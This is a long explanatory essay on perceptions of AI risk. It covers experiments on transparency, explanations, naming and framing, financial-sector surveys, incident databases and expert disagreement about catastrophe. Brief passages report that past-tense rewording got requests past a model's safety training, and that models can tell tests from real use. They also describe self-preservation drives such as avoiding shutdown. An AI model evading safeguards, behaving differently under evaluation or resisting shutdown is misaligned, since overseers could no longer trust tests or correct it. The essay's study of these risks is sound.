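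People overrate their understanding of many other things. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants felt sure they knew how zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail. This mistake is especially easy to make about another person's decisions. Everyone has made decisions, so a patient can imagine how she would judge a suspicious mole and assume the doctor thinks along the same lines, but she has no such starting point for an algorithm. Job and loan applicants probably make the same assumption about recruiters and bank staff.

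Human decisions can be opaque even to the people who make them. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

One reply is that a reason also commits the person who gives it. If a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, her colleagues will object, so she has a motive to stick to her stated reason. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, participants kept choosing the faces they had defended, including those they had originally turned down. The reasons they gave predicted their later choices even though they misdescribed the earlier ones. An algorithm's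 explanation usually comes from a second program that approximates the algorithm, and it doesn't constrain how the algorithm decides the next case. This gives human decision makers an advantage in some settings, although it doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes.

Cadario and colleagues also found that people became more willing to use the algorithm after brief interventions that increased their sense of understanding how it decided. A sixth study, with a sample of 14,013, found that this also worked in Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer. That is welcome if the app is accurate, but the advertisements increased people's sense of understanding without changing the app, so the same approach would presumably also help to sell an inaccurate one.

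### Seeing inside the model

Showing people how a system works is the obvious remedy for opacity. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps them use a model well, in four experiments with 3,800 online participants.

Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple statistical model, which multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed number and added up the results. Some had a model that used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group could see the numbers the model used, and the rest saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everybody judged the same flats, and the four groups with a model received the same predictions, so any difference between those four had to come from how the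 researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw how the two-feature model worked were much better at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But these participants followed the model's advice no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version, although following it would have improved their estimates for ordinary flats.

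The researchers then added two odd flats. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms a flat had, so a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms got $1.05 million for its bathrooms alone. People who could see the model's figure for bathrooms gave estimates closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not, even though they were best placed to notice the problem. The effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole. Results for the other odd flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were mixed.

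The most likely explanation is that the numbers distracted people from the flat. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared among participants who also saw a note pointing out that a flat was unusual. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who were then shown its workings corrected its mistakes better than people shown its workings in the first two experiments.

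The third experiment also measured how much people moved towards the model's prediction:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|*

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the prediction and scores 0.5. People shown the transparent two-feature model had similar scores to people shown the opaque eight-feature model, so seeing inside a simple model did not make people follow its advice more closely.

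These participants were online workers earning a small flat fee, and the model had at most eight features. A hospital manager has more at stake and can ask a specialist, but the documents she receives about an AI product are much longer than eight numbers. Her doctors might catch more of a dosing tool's errors if it flagged unusual patients than if it displayed its calculations.

### Explanations that reassure

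Explanations in plain words seem less likely to overwhelm people. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explain what an AI system based its outputs on. The charts covered seven decision scenarios, and participants saw them with and without a language model's written explanation. On five-point scales, the written explanation raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

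The AI systems were the same with and without the text, so the text had not made them safer. Truss and colleagues found signs that people trusted the systems more because they felt they understood them better, but did not test whether they did. An earlier study, which *Irresponsible Counselors* attributes to Chromik and colleagues, gives reason to doubt it, because people who read explanations of a model felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

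Chatbots explain themselves more directly, since many write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may leave out some of what shaped the answer. To find out how people respond to it, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people who had finished high school problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged whether eight answers from an AI model were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. The five groups of 25 saw different explanations. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are derived from the published statistics.

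| What people saw besides the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

These figures only weakly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that displayed reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so on balance the reasoning helped them. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The table does show that people who couldn't check an answer accepted about half of the wrong ones, whatever explanation they saw. Arguments on both sides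 gave the best result and are worth testing on a larger sample.

Opacity can therefore make an AI system seem more dangerous than it is, while apparent transparency can make it seem safer. Suppose two suppliers sell the same medical program, and one adds a panel that explains each result in friendly prose. A buyer may worry too much about the plain version because she compares it with a doctor whose thinking she wrongly believes she understands. She may also find the version with the panel too reassuring, although it makes the same mistakes. The experiments measured trust and willingness to use a system, which are close to risk perception but not identical to it.

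### When opacity is a good reason to worry

Opacity is still a good reason to be wary of an AI system when the opacity stops people from testing the system or challenging its decisions.

Testing doesn't require access to a system's internal workings. A bank can run 1,000 of its past loan applications through a supplier's program and count the mistakes. But if the supplier refuses to allow this, or changes the program afterwards without telling anyone, the bank has to rely on the supplier's claims about the failure rate.

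A mistake is less severe when the decision can be corrected and the harm made up for. Suppose a bank's loan program confuses an applicant with someone who has unpaid debts. If the bank can find out which record led to the refusal, the applicant can have that record corrected and may lose only a week. If nobody can, he may never get the loan, and the same confusion may harm other applicants. An opaque program therefore does more damage, even if it makes this mistake no more often than a transparent one.

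An explanation can help someone challenge a decision without describing everything inside the system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator who wants to know why somebody was denied a loan may need a different kind of explanation than a data scientist looking for faults does. They also cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions. The applicant needs to know which fact to dispute, and a full account of the network's calculations wouldn't tell them that.

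### What financial firms know about their AI

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms. Of those that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The gaps arose mainly because firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own.

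These gaps remained even though 81% of the firms using AI had some method for explaining it, most often one that ranks how much each input contributes to a prediction. The 34% may also be too high, because firms were rating their own understanding, and people often overestimate how much they understand. But the firms' claim is more plausible than it sounds, because only 17% of the AI uses they reported involved foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that are hardest to explain.

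The regulators published a new edition on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35%.

In the same survey, only 24% of firms said they had an in-depth understanding of their outside suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports. These figures don't show that understanding has fallen since 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI and the regulators warned that differences in who responded limit comparisons. They do describe the kind of opacity that justifies concern, since a firm that depends on assurances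 may have no evidence of its own. (How far suppliers' disclosure forms help buyers is a question for a later section.)

Some firms treat this opacity as a reason for caution. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting outside suppliers' AI, compared with 40% who named information security and the ability to keep operating through disruption. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of systems already in use, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

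Bank executives seem less put off by opacity than the people in Cadario and colleagues' experiments. In June and July 2026, the research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 of them in 31 countries, with sponsorship from the software companies SAS and Microsoft. Of these executives, 63% would consider a less transparent system if it performed better than one they could explain (EconoTimes, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, 2026). They may still think the opaque system is riskier but that the extra return justifies the risk, which can be reasonable if the bank tests the system thoroughly and can switch it off. But 42% of the executives said their banks had no "kill switch" to limit the damage when a model crosses preset boundaries, and 92% said at least one model was running outside formal governance.

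## How do names and framing change judgements of the same system?

A supplier can make a program look safer by adding a friendly explanation, giving it a new name or a human face, or reminding buyers how often people make mistakes. These are all examples of framing, meaning the words, comparisons and context in which people meet the same facts. In experiments, framing often changes what people think of an AI system, though the system's job sometimes affects their opinion much more. Most participants were members of the public, and only one of the experiments below studied decision makers.

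### Ten names for one machine

Officials use many names for software that makes or supports decisions. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI use "algorithms", "AI systems" and "robots", while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation refers to "automated means", as Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*

In the first experiment, 397 online participants, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". Without being told what the system did, they rated whatever the term brought to mind on six qualities. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings came from the term.

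| Quality | Share of variation due to the term |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% |
| Tangible | 36% |
| Capable | 18% |
| Controllable by humans | 14% |
| Human-like | 14% |
| Complex | 11% |

Participants in a study by Langer and colleagues found "artificial intelligence" less familiar than "algorithm" or "computer program", less controllable than "computer" or "robot", and more human-like than most of the other terms. In the psychometric studies, people tended to fear hazards that were new or hard to control, so calling a system AI may make it seem riskier. However, Langer and colleagues did not ask about risk, and their participants also thought AI more capable than most of the other terms suggested.

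The same people then rated how well their system would do 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). The table gives estimated ratings for five of the tasks under the names "artificial intelligence", "decision support system" (which had the lowest ratings) and "computer" (which had the highest).

| Task | "Decision support system" | "Artificial intelligence" | "Computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
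| Predict the weather | 3.64 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Evaluate X-rays and MRI scans | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| Predict reoffending | 2.41 | 2.55 | 2.59 |
| Evaluate job interviews | 1.92 | 2.06 | 2.11 |
| Diagnose mental illness | 1.80 | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Changing the system's name moved ratings by at most 0.18 points, while changing its task from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness moved them by 1.84 points. No name's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human hid some of the effect of names, because participants may have lumped all the terms together as "not a human".

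Names mattered more in the second experiment, in which 622 people read about a system that either assigned an employee factory machinery to check or evaluated his call-centre work from recordings of his calls. Overall, participants trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also trusted it more, and thought it fairer, when it assigned maintenance work.

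No name helped in every task. The "sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust of the six systems for evaluating Chris and the least for assigning his work. People trusted all six less than a human manager to evaluate him, so even the best name did not overcome their objection to a machine doing that job. For assigning work, they trusted four of the systems significantly less than a manager, but the differences for the "robot" and the "computer program" were not significant. A study that tested only one name could therefore have found either less trust in machines than in managers or no significant difference, depending on the name. Some of the variation between names may be due to chance, because each combination of name and task had only about 44 participants.

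Names can also affect what people do. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 115 and 568 participants, on predicting stock prices and measuring romantic attraction. Participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and gave its advice more weight, whether the task was objective or subjective.

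This could matter when a supplier builds a product on a general-purpose language model. A manager who distrusts the chatbot in her browser may accept advice from the same model once the supplier calls it a credit algorithm. Her reaction would be partly reasonable if the new name were evidence that the supplier had tested the product for credit decisions, but a supplier can use the name without doing any testing.

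### A chatbot called David

Suppliers can also make a product seem more like a person. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, most of them Americans, ask a chatbot for investment advice. Each participant saw one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), name (David or a code such as bot#156) and writing style (warm with small talk, or distant and procedural).

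Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted its competence, how warmly they felt towards it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, they rated the most human-like version 0.57 points more human-like than the most machine-like one. Averaged over the other features, the writing style changed this rating by 0.29 points, the photograph by 0.20 and the name David by only 0.01.

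The eight versions did not differ reliably in how much people trusted them. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that a face, a name or a friendly tone makes people trust a financial chatbot more.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. They base this on how each participant's answers related to one another. For each extra point of human likeness that people saw in the chatbot, they trusted its competence 0.218 points more. Each extra point of trust in its competence went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.07 points. But among people who trusted the chatbot's competence equally, those who found it one point more human-like saw 0.154 points *more* risk. The net result is a small increase:

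*0.154 − (0.218 × 0.320) ≈ 0.084*

People who found the chatbot more human-like therefore thought its recommendation slightly riskier overall. According to the paper's abstract, feelings of warmth also lowered perceived risk, but in the main analysis people with warmer feelings saw slightly more risk, and in another analysis there was no reliable link.

Knowledge of finance may change whether a human-like adviser seems more or less risky. Among people who rated their own financial knowledge low, each extra point of human likeness was associated with 0.093 points less perceived risk through trust in competence and 0.042 points more directly, though the direct effect was not distinguishable from zero. Among those who rated their knowledge high, the figures were 0.060 less and 0.161 more. A beginner may find a human-like adviser slightly reassuring, while someone who knows about investing may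 become more suspicious of it. However, the evidence that knowledge strengthens this suspicion is borderline, and Reani and colleagues did not test what people actually knew.

The participants also rated the risk of the investment, which is different from the risk of the chatbot. An investor can trust an adviser and still think the shares it recommends might crash. Everything the researchers measured, including age and education, accounted for only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

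Human-like descriptions can also obscure the human decisions behind AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the subject, warns that organisations and public institutions may do this by overstating how independent the systems are. If a benefits office tells a claimant that "the AI refused your claim", neither she nor a legislator who reads her complaint learns that a manager chose the threshold for refusal.

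### Thinking about recruiters first

People often judge an AI system by comparing it with the person it would replace, and an experiment shows how easily this comparison changes their judgement. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 members of YouGov's online panels in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, both if AI selected the candidates and if human recruiters did. A randomly chosen half considered AI first, and the rest considered human recruiters first.

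People were less concerned about discrimination by AI if they had just thought about human recruiters, and more concerned about discrimination by human recruiters if they had just thought about AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. The comparison therefore favoured AI whichever one people considered first. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

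Changing the order of two questions changed respondents' estimates, even though they received no new facts about either selection process. Comparing AI with humans can still be useful. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that measuring the harm from adopting AI requires comparing the AI with whatever it replaces. A public employer choosing between software and recruiters needs this comparison.

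However, the employer also needs to know how often human recruiters and the software each treat applicants unfairly. Suppose recruiters treat 6 of every 100 applicants unfairly. If the software treats 4 in 100 unfairly, comparing the two rightly makes the software look better. If it treats 9 in 100 unfairly, a reminder that recruiters are biased may still make the software look better, even though using it would make hiring less fair. The respondents had neither figure, so they had to rely on general impressions of people and machines.

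Stoeckel warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that people who want the public to accept AI may emphasise human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. This argument already seems to be in use. In interviews about AI hiring tools, participants presented AI as a way to expose or reduce the bias already present in human hiring, according to King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks*.

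Participants in the same interviews also reframed discrimination. When they admitted that AI might discriminate, they tended to describe this as a legal, reputational or managerial risk that the organisation could control, and rarely as a reason to reject the tool. An organisation that asks whether it can defend a tool in court may stop asking whether the tool treats applicants fairly. Good records and regular audits might satisfy the lawyers while applicants continue to lose jobs unfairly, although an audit that led the organisation to fix the tool would also help applicants.

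### What legislators clicked on

The one experiment on decision makers tested how to get their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to an online seminar about AI.

Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The researchers also varied the subject, with some emails covering the economy and competition between countries and others covering social and ethical effects. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

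Schiff and Schiff counted how many legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Stories raised this engagement by 30% relative to the control email, and factual information raised it about as much. For example, if 10 of every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in economic competition.

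The experiment measured clicks and attendance, and neither shows how risky a legislator thinks AI is. A legislator may open the story of Robert Williams because she fears facial recognition, is already drafting a bill about it, or is curious. A member of her staff may have clicked for her. The two stories could also lead to opposite policies, since fear of falling behind China is a reason to develop AI faster, while a wrongful arrest is a reason to restrict it. Equal numbers of clicks don't show that legislators found the two arguments equally convincing.

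The result does matter for who hears about AI risk. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, although those with fewer resources probably had less information already. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were also more likely to respond. The emails went out before ChatGPT, so they may have reached legislators who seldom heard about AI, whereas a similar email today would compete with many others.

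### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

The choice of frame matters most to critics who believe that attention to one kind of AI risk displaces attention to another. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Other critics say the focus on extinction benefits technology companies because it draws attention away from harms their products already cause. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks, disputes the *Nature* editorial.

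Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants in three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read that AI could cause a catastrophe, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

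Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Those who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, they should also have become less concerned about present harms. The table shows how their ratings of present harms differed from the control group's in an early experiment and in the third, which repeated the questions with 4,800 Americans.

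| Rating of present harms | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the critics. It came from the second experiment, in which the same headlines seemed to make people think present harms *more* likely. Hoes and Gilardi had planned 69 tests across the three experiments, enough that some would look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and only the rise of 0.18 in the first row of the table passed it. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and its published statistics make a true drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among the people it studied.

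Participants also thought that present harms were more likely than extinction, and that AI was more capable of causing them. Messages about present harms may therefore raise concern more easily than messages about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported it. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were asking which message gets a response, and that message need not describe the larger risk.

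The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read only five headlines, and they could give every harm a high rating. A parliamentary committee with time for four hearings has to choose, because a hearing on extinction takes the place of one on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also describes the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true, since the public could worry about every harm while an agency spends its budget on whatever its leaders talk about most.

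### From the public to decision makers

Framing probably affects decision makers, since it strongly affected the politicians whom Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested. The effect of the names and comparisons described here probably depends on how much else decision makers know at the time.

Participants in Langer and colleagues' first experiment knew only the system's name. A procurement officer knows little more when she sorts 60 products by their one-line descriptions to decide which need a closer look. She may pass over a product listed as "decision support" that she would have examined if the supplier had called it AI. The name probably matters less once she has test results and has talked to other customers. If so, names have their largest effect on which systems get examined, but this is an inference from studies of the public.

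The strong effect of the task is more likely to carry over, since the local officials Horowitz and Kahn surveyed also supported AI more for some uses than for others. It is sensible to pay more attention to what a system does than to what its supplier calls it.

An executive who is thinking of replacing staff with software has to compare the two, and the supplier's presentation may well begin with the mistakes that people make. Unlike the European survey respondents, she may have records of how often her own staff make such mistakes. If she also asks the supplier for the software's error rate on the same cases, she can make the comparison with figures instead of impressions. (How to present such figures, including probabilities, is a question for a later section.)

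Specialist knowledge may make people less easily swayed by a system's friendly manner, if the result for people who knew about finance holds more widely. But knowing a field is different from knowing about AI, so a hospital's finance director might be unmoved by a chatbot's friendliness when it discusses investments and still find it reassuring when it discusses drug doses.

None of these experiments told participants how often the system they were judging had failed, so the results don't show how much a name, a face or a comparison would still matter to a buyer who knew the measured failure rate.

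## Are technical assessments a sound yardstick?

It is fair to call a decision maker too calm or too alarmed for disagreeing with a technical assessment only if the assessment is accurate and leaves out nothing that matters. When someone has tested for a particular failure in the decision maker's own setting, the result is the best standard available. Technical assessments are much weaker on harms that build up slowly and on catastrophes that have never happened, and no test can settle how much weight consent or fairness deserves.

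### What a clean test can miss

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI risks "uneven". The evidence is now solid for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, while the case for some future risks rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Even the evidence on well-documented harms has gaps. Researchers know that criminals use AI for scams and blackmail but have little systematic data on how often.

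Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", where a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it does in use. Some tests, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by taking shortcuts, measure the wrong thing. Others miss easy variations. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

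A system can even pass a fair test and still do harm, because the test covers the model and the harm depends on how and where it is used. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe a high school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed the student. Suppose such a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless bags, so its supplier can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy on them. In a school where 1,000 students each carry a bag, it raises about one false alarm a day, or 180 in a school year. If a guard looks inside the bag, each alarm delays a student by a minute. If the school calls armed police, any alarm could end in an injury or worse, even though the detector's test result is the same.

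Jiao and colleagues also discuss a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a character. Safety tests often grade one reply at a time, so they can miss harm that develops over a long relationship even when each reply would pass. Jiao and colleagues do not report that this chatbot had passed any test, so the case shows a limit of the method rather than a good score that proved wrong.

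In an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment, and less often alongside defects in the model. This finding is provisional, because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about what had failed. Testing may also partly explain the pattern, because developers can fix or hold back models that fail tests, and the faults they catch this way never appear among the incidents.

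### Harms that nobody reports

Incident records start from real harm, but they don't fill all the gaps that testing leaves. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that an AI system was involved, and a record must survive. That record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

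A case must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the chances of passing each one multiply. In an invented example, a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow, diffuse harm has a 50% chance. The database would contain 53% of the dramatic cases (0.9^6) and 1.6% of the diffuse ones (0.5^6). If the two harms were equally common, the dramatic one would appear 34 times as common in the database.

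Several of these filters are known to work badly. Harms that accumulate without a single triggering event rarely appear, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes. Companies know most about their own failures, but documenting a harm can expose them to lawsuits, according to an article by the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a small fraction of media reports to that database, and that almost all the reports they submit are in English. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), such databases therefore over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

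Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring program in a country where people don't speak English. It penalises residents of certain postcodes, none of whom can afford to sue. No journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the program before anyone has named the problem.

Counts can also mislead about whether a risk is growing. Mengesha and colleagues compared the database's entries on chatbots and self-harm with their own estimates for the United States.

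| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The entries suggest that the problem grew sixfold, while the estimates suggest that the average conversation became safer but the total number of bad ones still rose, because many more people were using chatbots. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and a bad reply does not always cause an injury. But even if the estimate of 4 million is ten times too high, that leaves 400,000 conversations, compared with 12 entries, only half of which describe individual cases.

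None of this makes intuition a better guide, because intuition often draws on the same news. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes how coverage also moves between topics such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. So when an official checks her impressions against an incident count, both partly reflect the same coverage. Tests are more independent of the news. For example, Gray Swan's cheating tests showed how far apart Google's own models were, which nobody could have learned from headlines.

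### Specialists who disagree

Technical assessments also include specialists' estimates, and specialists disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of the concept.

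Respondents who knew the concept less well were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find such risks far-fetched have little reason to read about them, while people who worry about them may make a career of studying them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

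Two other results weaken the idea that ignorance is the main cause. 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which suggests that many had come across the idea without knowing its technical name. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions, but a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

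The risk assessment decision makers get depends on which specialists they ask. In Field's survey, specialists rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone a specialist in its dangers, and the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the others. The averages are rough, because about 10% of the people invited took part, including only about ten safety researchers.

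There is more agreement about everyday harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from June and July 2024 with a 2023 survey of the British public. Asked which negative effects AI could have on people's lives, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers didn't think AI could improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

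When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Another 4% named aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control. The others may still have thought catastrophe possible but worried more about something happening now. Even the most common answer, malicious use, drew only 11%, and Field cites a larger survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

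This comparison was between the British public and researchers in 92 countries, although researchers in the UK gave broadly similar answers to those elsewhere. Fewer than 8% of the invited researchers responded. If decision makers resemble the public here, which is an inference, those who put fraud and disinformation first agree with most AI researchers.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecast of roughly a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, yet their own panel's estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 was about seven times as high. The 3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, spent months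 debating risks and revising their forecasts.

| Event | Deadline | Who estimated it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Delphi panel | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | AI specialists in the tournament | 12% (median) |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.1% (median) |
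| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI specialists in the tournament | 3% (median) |
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.4% (median) |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, which is 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi panel's definition requires. Definitions make a large difference to the estimates. When the question changed from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity, the specialists' estimate rose fourfold and the superforecasters' more than fivefold. But definitions can't explain why specialists gave estimates six to eight times as high as superforecasters did on identical questions, and months of debate did little to reduce that disagreement.

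The type of average matters too. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median estimate that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16% because some people gave very high numbers. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median estimate of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so part of that answer must have come from the wording. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Small changes in their definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

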